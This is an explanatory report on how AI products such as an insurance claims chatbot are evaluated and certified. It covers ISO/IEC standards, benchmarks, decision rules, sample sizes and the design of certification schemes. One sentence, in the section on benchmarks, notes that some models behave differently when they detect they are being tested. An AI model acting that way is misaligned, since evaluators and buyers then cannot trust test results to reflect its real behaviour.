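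The purpose of an evaluation affects which criteria are suitable. JSA distinguishes four purposes: choosing a product for a specific use, checking it against a quality standard, checking it against agreed requirements, and judging whether it suits the market. A list of requirements is enough to show whether a chatbot passes, but is a poor basis for scoring quality. If both suppliers' chatbots meet every requirement, the insurer learns little about which is better. To score quality, evaluators need a set of criteria and priorities that a government, industry association or company has defined in advance for that type of product. ISO/IEC 25040 calls this a diagnostic model.

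Evaluators also have to decide how much rigour they need, including how closely repeated measurements should agree. In JSA's examples, official certification requires an independent evaluator and a high level of rigour, while a low level is enough for a supplier's own declaration. The cost depends heavily on how many things the client wants to know and how accurately.

The final report has to include the requirements, the plan, the results, any limitations or problems, the evaluator's qualifications, and whatever else another evaluator would need to repeat the work. This can conflict with the rule that evaluators must return, store or securely destroy the material they received, as the client requires. If the test claims contain customers' personal details and the laboratory destroys those claims, a later evaluator can follow the same procedure but not on the same claims.

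Even when everyone accepts the measurements, the evaluator still has to choose how to combine them. Trenta describes an overall score in which the evaluator divides each measured value by the best value on record, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose Chatbot X rules correctly on 92 per cent of ordinary claims but only 60 per cent of badly spelled ones, while Chatbot Y manages 84 and 81 per cent. The best values are 96 and 90 per cent. Y scores higher, by 0.88 to 0.87, if ordinary claims count for 70 per cent of the score, but X scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.88, if they count for 80 per cent. Because the ranking depends on the weights, a buyer should look at the separate results too.

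### What ISO/IEC TS 25058 adds for AI

ISO/IEC TS 25058 explains what to consider when evaluating each sub-characteristic of the quality model for an AI system. For functional correctness, besides expert panels and metamorphic tests, it lists comparison with a similar or existing system, scenarios written by the people concerned, simulation, field trials and tests of specific risks. It also recommends checking correctness on live data after release.

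Some of the guide's advice is practical. For example, evaluators should measure response times in the production environment, because a system may slow down if it is being retrained on the same computers that serve customers. For many of the older sub-characteristics, however, the guide mainly refers readers to ISO/IEC 25023, a 2016 standard with measures for ordinary software.

The guide "does not state exact measurements and thresholds" because ISO/IEC believes these depend on the nature of each system. This is reasonable for a guide that has to cover both chatbots and factory robots, and whose stated purpose is to help developers. But two laboratories that follow it may choose to measure different quantities, so their results may not be comparable. ISO has marked the document for revision, and the new edition is meant to supply measures.

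### Standards for particular test methods

Other standards deal with individual methods in more detail. The simplest part of the chatbot's task is to classify each claim, for example as "covered" or "not covered". ISO/IEC TS 4213 (ISO/IEC, 2022) specifies how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers. Its successor, which ISO/IEC (2026) has issued for comment as a draft international standard dated July 2026, will also cover regression (predicting a number, such as the cost of a repair), clustering and recommendation. Neither version covers writing free text, so the standard can help a laboratory report how often the chatbot's rulings are right, but not whether its explanations are.

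The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is an overview. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network has a particular robustness property. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which can explore a much wider range of inputs than formal methods but don't provide proof. Voting on the draft of part 3 had closed by 28 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's listing.

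The ISO/IEC (2025) draft of part 3 comes closest to making robustness measurable. The developer first describes the domain, meaning the inputs the system is supposed to handle, and the disturbances it is likely to meet. Testers then measure how far performance drops under each disturbance separately, where possible, and under meaningful combinations. For the chatbot, they could measure the error rate on 400 clearly written claims and again on the same claims with typical spelling mistakes. If the error rate rises from 8 to 14 per cent, performance has dropped by six percentage points. They would then repeat the test with hurried, incomplete messages, and with messages that are both hurried and misspelled.

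The draft also separates robustness inside the intended domain from robustness outside it. In its example, background noise is an expected disturbance for a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, while Austrian German is outside the recogniser's intended domain. Testing it with Austrian speakers is still informative, but doesn't imply that the developer designed it for them. Similarly, if a supplier offers a chatbot only in German, the report should list its Turkish results separately.

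Developers must set and justify thresholds, and reassess robustness at intervals that reflect the risk. They also choose which disturbances to test against, so two suppliers can both follow the draft but test different spelling mistakes and report figures that a buyer cannot compare.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems in general. ISO/IEC (2025) published part 2, an overview, in November 2025. SGS, a large testing and certification company, calls it the first milestone of the series in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026). Part 2 adapts existing software testing standards to AI and uses risks to decide which tests to run. It adds two stages, one for the quality of the data and one for the model by itself, which normally come before testers check whether the components work together. ISO/IEC considers it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically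 once the system is in use.

Other parts have taken longer. Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation. Its final draft had gone back to the committee by October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and ISO/IEC registered a second final draft on 6 February 2026. Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. SGS described Part 7 as still under development in January 2026.

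Part 8 is the most relevant to the insurer, because it concerns generative AI systems that take text and reply with text. The project began on 12 September 2025, according to ISO/IEC's entry in the German register. Singapore proposed it, and delegates discussed it at a committee meeting there in April 2026. SmartCitiesWorld reports that Part 8 focuses on benchmarking and red teaming and is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare. It will also explain how to interpret and document them. ISO/IEC's latest entry lists it only as an approved work item with a working group draft, so laboratories that test claims chatbots in late 2026 still have to design much of the procedure themselves.

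ITU was quicker to publish a more general document, Recommendation ITU-T F.748.77 on assessing foundation models, which it approved on 14 December 2025 and published on 11 March 2026. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which suppliers build products such as chatbots. According to *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, by the digital policy project CADE, the assessor analyses the requirements, prepares the environment and datasets, runs the tests, analyses the results and may publish them. The criteria include accuracy, reliability, security and real-world applicability. Testing tools should give consistent results, disclose their metrics and not favour particular models.

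This is a sensible workflow, but it resembles the one in ISO/IEC 25040 and, at least in CADE's account, does not specify a test set or a measurand. ITU was much more specific in its 2020 recommendation on processors for neural networks, which specifies a model (ResNet-50), a collection of images (ImageNet) and a target accuracy of 74.9 per cent. In 2024, Trenta considered it the only standard to specify both the training scenario and the target value. It is easier to be this precise about a processor because every laboratory can run the same model on the same images, whereas each insurer has its own policies.

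### Do benchmarks measure what people think they measure?

Since the standards supply few ready-made tests, developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark has construct validity if its score reflects the ability that people infer from it. If a supplier reports that its model scores 95 per cent on multiple-choice questions about insurance law, the score is evidence that the model knows some insurance law. It is much weaker evidence that the finished chatbot will ask a customer how long her pipe had been leaking or look up the right version of her policy.

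A laboratory looking for a ready-made measure of a complete chatbot will probably have few to choose from. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rismani and colleagues in which over 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI assessed the model and only 3 per cent assessed the full system. These figures count measures, not how often people use them, so they don't show what share of actual evaluations cover the full system.

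Davis and colleagues looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. They screened 4,259 documents, mostly found through database searches in November 2024, and kept 58. Of these, 65.5 per cent proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Generative, general-purpose and multimodal systems together accounted for only 29.3 per cent. The survey excluded ISO and IEEE standards, as well as benchmarks that did not mention auditing, so it provides little evidence about either. The results do suggest that, by 2024, researchers had proposed many ways to audit whole systems but had seldom tried one another's methods.

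Davis and colleagues describe how aerospace auditors test for faults at the level where they occur, so finding a fault of the whole system requires testing all of it. The same rule would help the insurer. If the chatbot's language model is excellent but the software around it retrieves last year's policy, only a test of the complete product will reveal the problem.

According to Trenta, the differences that make AI products hard to compare also make benchmark results hard to reproduce. *Papers with Code*, an online collection of research results, made comparison easier by having all models for a task run on the same data, but in a simplified environment that, in Trenta's view, could not represent real use. A test that is easy to repeat may therefore be less realistic. In a draft report, ISO/IEC (2024) examines whether a compromise is feasible, using graded benchmarks that take account of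 a system's complexity and context of use.

A benchmark's grading scale can also change. AILuminate grades a chatbot by comparing how many unacceptable responses it gives with how many several reference models give. MLCommons chose these models to reflect the best openly available models of a limited size. If the reference models in a later version are safer, an unchanged chatbot could get a lower grade. A buyer who compares grades from different years needs to know which reference models were used for each.

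Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so even a valid and reproducible score may not reflect their behaviour with ordinary customers.

### The missing measurands and reference data

Besides the missing measurands for bias and robustness, Kuch and Kirmes wanted test procedures that researchers have validated on many different systems and, where applicable, calibrated. A laboratory can calibrate a kitchen scale with a weight that another body has measured, but it has no equivalent for a claims chatbot. Kuch and Kirmes therefore raised the possibility of reference datasets, perhaps synthetic, and suggested that ISO 17034, an existing standard for producers of reference materials, could be a basis for creating them.

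Standard-setters have since made the most progress on robustness. When ISO/IEC publishes part 3 of the 24029 series, laboratories will have a common statistical method, although disturbances and thresholds will still vary by product.

Bias is further from being measured repeatably. The overview of AI testing includes stages at which testers can look for bias, and defines it as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain people, groups or objects compared with others. The definition does not specify which difference to measure. Suppose the chatbot wrongly rejects 10 per cent of German speakers' valid claims and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of their invalid ones, while for Turkish speakers the figures are reversed. If half of each group's claims are valid, both groups have an overall error rate of 6 per cent, so a laboratory that compares those rates will find no bias. If it compares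 wrongful rejections instead, it will find a gap of eight percentage points to the disadvantage of German speakers.

There is little sign that anyone has filled the gap in reference data. OIML, the international body for legal metrology, deals with measuring instruments such as shop scales. Its October 2026 list, *International Standards on AI*, includes vocabularies, management standards, documents on data quality and the draft on certification schemes, but no reference dataset and no standard dedicated to measuring bias. The list is a selection that also leaves out the 24029 and 42119 series, so such a dataset or standard could exist without appearing on it. But legal metrologists have a professional interest in calibration and would have good reason to include reference data if they knew of any.

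Reference data for chatbots would also pose a problem that reference weights don't. If an independent body published a set of claims with agreed rulings, anyone could check the rulings, but suppliers could train their chatbots on them. If it kept the claims secret, outsiders would have to trust that the rulings were right. It could replace the claims every year and publish the old ones, but it would then need to show that each new set was as difficult as the last. Otherwise, a chatbot's error rate could change because the test had become easier or harder.

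## How does a measurement become a requirement that a product can fail?

If a laboratory reports that a chatbot is wrong 8 per cent of the time, that measurement alone does not determine whether the chatbot passes or fails. That judgment requires a limit on the error rate and a decision rule for determining whether the chatbot meets the limit, given the measured result and its uncertainty.

Much of what standards bodies publish about AI quality is guidance that sets no limits. Suppose the guidance is to "consider robustness". One supplier tests its chatbot on 5,000 misspelled claims, while another discusses robustness for ten minutes in a meeting. Both have considered it, so an assessor has no grounds to fail either. ISO and IEC use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. ISO/IEC's drafters point out that their 2024 text on certification schemes for AI, now the draft ISO/IEC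 42007, contains no "shall" provisions. It can help someone write a scheme, but an assessor can't use it to pass or fail a chatbot.

A product can fail the requirement "the chatbot shall give a wrong answer to fewer than 1 per cent of home insurance claims described in German" if the document also defines a wrong answer. Assessors then know what to count, and a chatbot that is wrong on 3 per cent of these claims does not conform.

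### How to write a requirement

ISO/IEC 17007 offers guidance to anyone who writes requirements for others to check, and it lists insurance organisations among its users. The first edition, *Guidance for drafting normative documents suitable for use for conformity assessment* (ISO, 2009), recommends stating requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances where relevant, and including the method for verifying them. The guide that ISO/IEC 17007 replaced (ISO, 1994) already recommended specifying limits, tolerances and test methods.

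ISO prefers requirements to specify performance rather than design because this leaves room for new technology. If the insurer required the chatbot to search a database of policy clauses before each answer, it would exclude a supplier with a better way to get the answer right.

The second edition, which ISO (2026) published in February 2026, updates the five principles of the first:

- Keep different types of provisions apart. Requirements for the product, methods for single activities such as tests, and rules for the whole assessment each have their own place.
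- Stay neutral about who does the checking. A supplier, a buyer and an independent body should all be able to use the same requirement, which rules out "robust in the certifier's opinion".
- Base the rules for assessment on its usual functions, from selection to surveillance.
- Give enough detail for different assessors to reach comparable results.
- Use the existing international standards on conformity assessment.

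In ISO's draft of the second edition, the reason for the first principle is partly legal. The supplier must meet the requirements and the certifier must follow the rules for assessment, so a contract or regulation can refer each party to the right document. The requirements document may include a test method in a separate section if results would not be repeatable without it. A limit on a chatbot's error rate needs a test method because the rate depends on the mix of claims and on how the laboratory marks the answers.

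If a requirement cites another document without its year, the latest version normally applies, and ISO warns that the content may change. An insurer that demands a certain AILuminate grade for a chatbot without naming the version has this problem, since a new version may compare the chatbot with safer models.

Some of ISO's own examples are hard to apply. One specifies a security management system by the effectiveness of the security environment and by continual improvement. This specification has no limiting value, and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company meets it.

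### Properties that nobody can assess

The June 2024 drafting note for ISO/IEC 42007 applies a similar test to the standard's list of 25 AI properties. The list is expected to shrink because anyone who wants to keep a property will eventually have to describe it "in some measurable and assessable way", either directly or by reference to another document.

A property can pass this test without a number. For example, transparency could become the requirement that "every rejection shall name the policy clause on which it is based", which an assessor can check by reading a sample of rejections. Trustworthiness is harder to turn into a requirement because the drafters would have to break it down into properties such as accuracy and security, which are already on the list.

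The test prevents certificates for properties that nobody has defined, but a property can also fail it because researchers have not yet found a good measurand. If a scheme drops fairness for this reason, a chatbot that often misjudges Turkish speakers' claims can still get a certificate, and a buyer may not notice that the certificate doesn't cover fairness. Drafters may also be tempted to keep a difficult property in the scheme by substituting a requirement that is easy to check, such as "the supplier shall have a fairness policy".

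### Limits on results, process and documents

A requirement about a policy is assessable, and a supplier without a policy will fail it. But the chatbot cannot fail it, however badly it treats customers. The same applies to robustness:

| What the requirement concerns | Example | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The chatbot shall answer fewer than 1% of misspelled claims wrongly | A chatbot that makes too many errors |
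| Process | The supplier shall test each new version on misspelled claims | A supplier that skips the test |
| Document | The supplier shall keep a report on robustness | A supplier that has no report |

A chatbot that gets 30 per cent of misspelled claims wrong can satisfy the second and third requirements if the supplier has run the test and written down the result.

*Normes techniques et éthique de l'IA* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2023) surveyed standards that deal with ethical aspects of AI. It found standards for governance, such as how to consult the people affected by a system, and for measurement, such as how to calculate bias, but none that prescribed the results a system had to achieve.

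Some commentators on the 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 objected to relying on management system requirements at all. An organisation with a management system sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and both the objectives and the assessments may fall short of what others would accept. A supplier could decide that 10 per cent wrong answers is good enough, consistently meet that target, and still have an orderly management system.

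Requirements on process are still useful where testing the product is not enough. In 1994, ISO advised against requirements on how a product is made unless drafters had no other way to describe it adequately. Kuch and Kirmes believe that roughly this exception applies to complex AI models for some technical requirements. They are probably right about rare and dangerous errors. If a chatbot tells one customer in a million to touch a wet fuse box, a laboratory would need about three million answers without such an error to rule out that rate. The insurer is better off requiring the supplier to monitor conversations and to be able to stop the chatbot quickly. But a laboratory can count ordinary wrong rulings, so there is little reason to accept a process requirement instead of a limit on them.

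### Who should set the limit

Kuch and Kirmes count thresholds among the missing links. They expect standardisation experts to agree on measurands that scientists have shown to be objective. That would settle how to measure, but not fully where to set the thresholds.

Suppose 100,000 customers a year ask the chatbot about a loss. A limit of 1 per cent allows almost 1,000 wrong answers, and a limit of 0.5 per cent allows almost 500. Engineers can estimate the cost of meeting the lower limit, and a laboratory can check whether the supplier has met it. But it is a value judgment whether sparing 500 customers a wrong answer is worth that cost.

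Gornet and Maxwell argue that standard-setters often present such choices as purely technical. Their main example is fairness, which has many mathematical definitions, some of them incompatible. Critics accused COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, of penalising African Americans under one definition, but it was fair under another. Suppliers may therefore publish only the measure that makes their product look fair. An ISO/IEC report on bias lists many definitions of fairness without identifying the best one, so whoever writes the requirement has to choose.

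Suppliers have an interest in a lenient limit, and a certifier that sets its own limits may attract more clients by making them lenient. Even the insurer buying the chatbot saves money whenever it wrongly rejects a claim and the customer gives up. Customers lose out from that error, so the limit on wrongful rejections should come from someone who answers to them, such as an insurance regulator or a scheme owner that gives consumer groups a vote. An international standards committee is less suitable. Gornet and Maxwell report that industry is the largest stakeholder group in ISO, and that consumer associations have no official right to take part in ISO and IEC work.

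### Passing a bad product and failing a good one

Even with an agreed limit, a laboratory sees only a sample of the chatbot's answers. By chance, a chatbot that breaks the limit may pass, which harms buyers and customers, or one that meets it may fail, which harms the supplier. ISO (2012) calls the probabilities of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, and explains that assessors can choose the acceptance limit to balance them.

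This choice is part of the decision rule. Morehouse's *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) cites ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, which defines a decision rule as a rule that describes how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it states that something conforms. Eurachem's *ILAC publishes revision of ILAC Guidance on Conformity and Decision Rules* distinguishes two main types of decision rule.

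Under simple acceptance, also called "shared risk", a product passes if the measured value is within the limit. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, warns that the risk of a wrong decision can be as high as 50 per cent when the result is on or near the limit. Alternatively, the laboratory can set an acceptance limit stricter than the real one. The gap between the two is called a guard band. For example, the laboratory might pass only chatbots with a measured error rate below 0.7 per cent to show that the true rate is below 1 per cent.

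An appendix to *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body UKAS, covers the problem with rules that ignore uncertainty. One of its examples allows simple acceptance only if the uncertainty is small enough. Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission quotes the preamble to ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), which says that no single rule can cover every kind of test. The people who set the limit therefore need to specify the decision rule too.

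### How many answers a laboratory needs

Suppose the requirement is an error rate below 1 per cent, and the insurer wants 95 per cent confidence. A chatbot with a true error rate of 1 per cent or more must then have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

The simplest test allows no errors. If a chatbot is wrong 1 per cent of the time, its chance of giving n correct answers in a row is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5 per cent at n = 299, so the laboratory needs 299 answers without an error. As a rule of thumb, the number of answers needed is three divided by the error limit, so a limit of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000.

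If the laboratory wants to allow one error, it has to add the chance of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that works is 473.

Both tests protect the insurer, but they can fail a supplier whose product meets the requirement. A chatbot that is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time easily meets it, yet its chance of giving 299 correct answers in a row is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22 per cent. To pass this chatbot at least nine times in ten while protecting the insurer equally well, the laboratory must check 2,546 answers and allow up to 17 errors.

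The table compares these tests with simple acceptance on 300 answers, under which a chatbot with two errors passes because 2/300 is below 1 per cent. The last three columns show how often chatbots with different true error rates would pass.

| Test | Highest measured rate that passes | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers, up to 2 errors (simple acceptance) | 0.67% | over 99% | 81% | 42% |
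| 299 answers, no errors | 0% | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 473 answers, up to 1 error | 0.21% | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 2,546 answers, up to 17 errors | 0.67% | over 99% | 91% | 5% |

The first and last tests happen to allow the same maximum share of wrong answers, but a chatbot that is wrong 1 per cent of the time is eight times as likely to pass the first test as the last. A report that a chatbot "scored 0.67 per cent" is therefore of little use unless it also gives the number of answers.

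If two lawyers each need five minutes to mark an answer, the 299-answer test takes about 50 hours of work and the 2,546-answer test takes about 424. A supplier can avoid much of this work by making its chatbot's error rate so far below the limit that it is likely to pass a smaller test. A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent would pass the 473-answer test 92 per cent of the time.

The share of certified chatbots that meet the requirement depends partly on which chatbots apply, so 95 per cent confidence doesn't mean that 95 per cent of them meet it. Suppose 100 chatbots take the 299-answer test, 80 with a true error rate of 1 per cent, which misses the requirement, and 20 with a rate of 0.5 per cent, which meets it. On average, about four of the 80 and between four and five of the 20 will pass, so nearly half of the certificates will go to chatbots that miss the requirement. With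 the 2,546-answer test, about four of the 80 and 18 of the 20 will pass, so failing fewer good chatbots also makes a certificate better evidence that a chatbot meets the requirement.

### When the limit has to hold for every group

A chatbot can have a low average error rate and still serve one group of customers badly. Suppose an insurer has ten equally large groups of customers, and its chatbot is wrong 5 per cent of the time for one group and 0.1 per cent of the time for each of the others. Its overall error rate is 0.59 per cent, and the chatbot would pass the 2,546-answer test about three times in four.

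The requirement can prevent this by setting the limit for each group separately. The laboratory then needs 299 error-free answers from every group, or 2,990 in total. Dividing 299 answers among the groups would leave about 30 for each, and 30 correct answers show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a group's error rate is below about 9.5 per cent.

A chatbot with an error rate of 0.5 per cent in every group would pass the test for any one group 22 per cent of the time. It has to pass for all ten groups, and its chance of doing so is about three in ten million. If the laboratory used the 2,546-answer test for each group, it would need 25,460 answers, and the chatbot would still pass only 37 per cent of the time. Raising that to 90 per cent takes about 4,500 answers per group, or 45,000 in total. At the rate above, the two lawyers would spend about 7,500 hours marking them.

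Few suppliers will pay for this. The scheme owner could set a looser limit for each group than for all customers together, or require separate results only for the groups most at risk. Either choice affects how much protection a small group gets, so whoever sets the limit should make that choice.

### When a supplier keeps trying

The 5 per cent risk applies to a single attempt. Suppose a supplier's chatbot has a true error rate of 1 per cent, and the supplier runs the 299-answer test ten times, with new questions each time and without improving the chatbot between attempts. The chatbot's chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.0495)¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the supplier shows the insurer only a successful report, the insurer will not know about the failed attempts.

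A ban on repeated attempts would be unfair to good suppliers, since a chatbot with an error rate of 0.5 per cent will fail the first attempt 78 per cent of the time. The scheme could instead make the test stricter. If each attempt required 528 error-free answers, a chatbot with a 1 per cent error rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing even once in ten tries. But the chatbot with a 0.5 per cent error rate would then pass a single attempt only 7 per cent of the time. A larger test that rarely fails good products is better, because it gives honest suppliers less reason to retake it. The scheme should also make suppliers register each attempt before it begins, including attempts at other laboratories, and publish the number of attempts with the result.

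### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations assume that the answers are independent. A laboratory that phrases each of 30 claims in ten ways gets 300 answers, but the chatbot may get all ten versions of a claim right or wrong together. In the worst case, the 300 answers provide no more evidence than 30 independent ones.

The claims also have to be a random sample from real use. If the laboratory collects them during a quiet summer, it may learn little about the error rate after a winter storm, when customers write in a hurry and ask about damage that the chatbot has rarely handled.

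The calculations also assume that the laboratory marks every answer correctly. If the judge marks 2 per cent of right answers as wrong, even a perfect chatbot would pass the 299-answer test only about 0.2 per cent of the time. To apply a 1 per cent limit, a laboratory needs a marking method with an error rate well below 1 per cent.

Finally, the chatbot must stay the same, because even 2,546 answers are evidence only about the version that gave them.

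## What must a certification scheme contain besides its requirements?

Besides a limit on the error rate and a test with 2,546 answers, the certification scheme must specify who may run the test, which version of the chatbot the certificate covers, and what happens when the supplier changes the chatbot. ISO/IEC 17065 contains binding rules for bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17067 contains advice for people who write schemes. The draft ISO/IEC 42007 adapts that advice to AI.

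### Rules for the certifier

ISO/IEC 17065, *Requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services*, applies to certifiers of any product, process or service, including AI products. It requires certifiers to be competent, consistent and impartial, but sets no requirements for what they certify. The current edition dates from 2012 and replaced a guide from 1996.

Much of the certifier's work comes after it issues the certificate. The contents list of the 2012 ISO/IEC edition has entries for a directory of certified products, surveillance, changes that affect certification, and suspending or withdrawing certificates.

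A certifier needs the supplier's cooperation to do this and has to secure it in advance. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021), from an American accreditation body, requires the client to give the certifier access to documents, equipment, sites, staff and subcontractors, arrange for the investigation of complaints, and keep its advertising within the scope of the certificate. A similar checklist from Hong Kong's accreditation service, HKAS's *HKCAS 013 Annex II* (2024), also requires that products still in production continue to meet the requirements.

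Giving the certifier access to subcontractors could be the hardest of these duties for a chatbot supplier. Many suppliers rent their language model from another company, which may refuse to show its records to a certifier. The supplier should therefore negotiate this access before it applies for a certificate.

The standard is under revision. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft amendment that often replaces "requirements" with "rules and procedures" where the text refers to a scheme. The new wording is clearer because it separates requirements, which apply to the chatbot, from rules about how to certify, which apply to the certifier. A final draft of the whole standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026), was open for comment in Europe until October 2026.

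### Scheme types

The scheme owner decides how much checking, called surveillance, takes place after certification. The owner is whoever develops and maintains the scheme, such as a regulator, a trade association or the certifier itself. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 17067 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes seven common types of scheme for products, services and processes. All seven include an initial assessment, a decision and a certificate, but they differ in their surveillance. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

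| Type | Checks after the certificate | Equivalent for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | None; the certificate covers a product type, based on samples | Test version 3.2 once |
| 1b | None; the certificate covers a whole batch | Test the copies delivered to three insurers |
| 2 | Samples from the market | Put claims to the live chatbot, as a customer would |
| 3 | Samples from the factory, and the production process | Test new versions before release and examine how the supplier develops them |
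| 4 | Samples from the factory, the market or both, and the production process | Test new versions, the live chatbot or both, and examine development |
| 5 | As type 4, with an audit of the management system instead of or alongside the check on production | Also audit how the supplier approves changes and handles errors |
| 6 | The service or process, and the management system | Examine the whole claims service, including how staff take over conversations |

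Testing samples from the market reveals any damage that happens during distribution, but collecting them can be expensive, and customers already have the product by the time a fault is found. Testing samples from the factory reveals faults earlier but misses those that arise on the way to the customer. For example, a chatbot that passes every test at the supplier may give wrong rulings at an insurer whose database still contains last year's policies. A good scheme for chatbots would therefore test them both before release and in live use.

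ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), which started the work on ISO/IEC 42007, names types 5 and 6 as part of its basis. Type 5 suits a chatbot that the insurer installs as a finished product. Type 6 suits it better if the supplier runs the chatbot for a monthly fee and keeps changing it, because the insurer is then buying a service.

The type number describes the kind of surveillance, not how strict it is, so a type 5 certificate could still be based on a test with 20 easy claims.

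### Draft guidance for AI schemes

ISO/IEC 42007 will supplement ISO/IEC 17067, and the German accreditation body DAkkS expects its publication in late 2027. The provisions of ISO/IEC 42007 described below come from the working draft of June 2024. That draft contains written guidance on the object of assessment, risk, requirements, assessment activities, competence and the content of certificates, but only headings and notes on appeals, surveillance, suspension and the end of a scheme. The notes are mostly instructions to copy or adapt the text of the revised ISO/IEC 17067, so the details on those subjects below come from the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 17067.

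According to ISO, the draft of ISO/IEC 42007 that went out for public comment in August 2026 has the same title and scope as the 2024 draft. DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives its length as 24 pages, down from 38. The 2024 draft included a bibliography of about ten pages and many notes to the committee, so the shorter length doesn't necessarily mean that any guidance was removed. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists a joint working group of the AI committee and CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, as responsible. These sources don't confirm that any particular provision from 2024 is still in the draft, so scheme owners should take their wording from the newer version.

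### Which chatbot the certificate covers

According to the 2024 draft, the scheme owner should have a process for identifying the AI system unambiguously. The owner can name the systems itself or let suppliers describe their own within set limits. Either way, the description should include the system's purpose and intended use, its components, its inputs and outputs, the life cycle stages the assessment covers, and the properties to assess.

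Identifying what is certified in the claims chatbot takes more than a product name and version number, because its answers also depend on the language model, the supplier's written instructions to the model, the software that looks up policy clauses, and the insurer's database. If the certificate covers only the supplier's software, nobody has assessed whether the chatbot finds the right policy.

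The description of intended use can account for vulnerable users, such as children or elderly people, and state what the system is not for. For a chatbot certified for home insurance in German, the description could exclude travel policies and use in Turkish.

There is still no common way to write such descriptions. BSI, the British standards body, lists a later proposal for a standard on the subject, ISO/IEC NP 26741, which argues that ISO/IEC 42007 does not define how to describe the object of assessment. Without a common method, one certifier may include the insurer's database in "the chatbot" while another leaves it out.

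### How much to assess

ISO/IEC advises scheme owners to let risk determine which AI systems a scheme covers, which properties it includes, which requirements it sets and how thorough the assessment is. This is partly to avoid schemes that cost a lot and add little. A chatbot that suggests rulings to a claims handler could get a lighter assessment than one that answers customers directly, since the handler may catch its mistakes. The owner should also make sure users learn about the remaining risks and limitations.

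The draft recommends that requirements refer to all laws and regulations relevant to the AI system wherever it is intended for use, which is probably too ambitious. For the chatbot, these could include insurance law, consumer law, data protection law and the AI Act, and the certifier would need specialists in each. A scheme that lists the specific legal provisions it covers would have a narrower scope, but the insurer could rely on it more.

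The scheme owner also has to specify the assessment activities, including how to draw samples and which test methods to use. It should state whether earlier results count, and whether that includes the supplier's own tests. The activities can include validation, which in conformity assessment means confirming that a claim about a future use is plausible, and verification, which means confirming that a claim is true. AI developers use the same two words for a stage of building a system, so a supplier that reports it has "validated" its chatbot may only mean that its engineers tested it.

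### Matching each part to an assessment

Kuch and Kirmes list the types of assessment that suit each part of an AI system. The table follows their list and adds hypothetical examples for the chatbot.

| Part | Type of assessment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Audit | Check whether the supplier follows its own procedure for approving new versions |
| Dataset | Inspection, testing | Look for outdated policies and count wrong labels |
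| Model | Inspection, validation, testing | Measure how often the language model misreads a clause |
| Software for users | Inspection, testing | Check that the button for reaching an employee works |
| Hardware | Inspection, testing | Measure response times during a storm |
| Whole system | Certification, including surveillance | Put complete claims to the finished chatbot and decide on a certificate |

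A certifier can combine these activities in one scheme and decides case by case which apply. But good results for the parts don't replace a test of the complete chatbot.

Kuch and Kirmes also distinguish simple systems, in which people can read the rules that produce each answer, from opaque ones. If the chatbot ran on written rules, an inspector could find the one that rejects slow leaks and confirm that it applies to every claim. A deep neural network has no such rule to read. Kuch and Kirmes conclude that certifiers have to assess opaque models indirectly, through the supplier's management system and monitoring during operation.

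A laboratory can test an opaque model directly, and the paper's table lists testing for models. But because the model is opaque, the laboratory cannot generalise from a rule to cases that nobody tested. Monitoring helps with those cases because it can reveal errors that the test set missed. A scheme for opaque models therefore needs both direct tests and indirect checks.

### Who may assess

The 2024 draft assigns a competence standard to each activity, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing, ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection, and ISO/IEC 17065 for product certification. For most activities, a body can show that it meets the standard through accreditation, membership of a group whose members assess one another, or its own declaration.

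Letting certifiers declare their own competence may be tolerable while a scheme is new and no accreditation body has experience with it, but the certificate should then disclose that the scheme owner relied on the certifier's own declaration.

According to ANAB, an American accreditation body, the rules for the certifier's own staff don't apply to people at an outside organisation to which the certifier has outsourced the evaluation. Other standards govern those people's competence, such as ISO/IEC 17025 if the organisation is a laboratory. Inspection bodies have a new edition of their standard to follow, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026).

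These standards are all general, so the scheme owner has to add the expertise the product calls for. A team assessing the claims chatbot needs insurance lawyers to mark the answers and a statistician to draw the sample, since even an experienced software auditor may have neither skill.

ISO/IEC suggests that owners also check the certifiers' work by repeating or examining selected assessments, and allows them to keep the details of these checks confidential. If the owner of the chatbot scheme secretly had a second laboratory repeat one test in twenty, a careless certifier would risk being caught.

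### The dispute over joint certification

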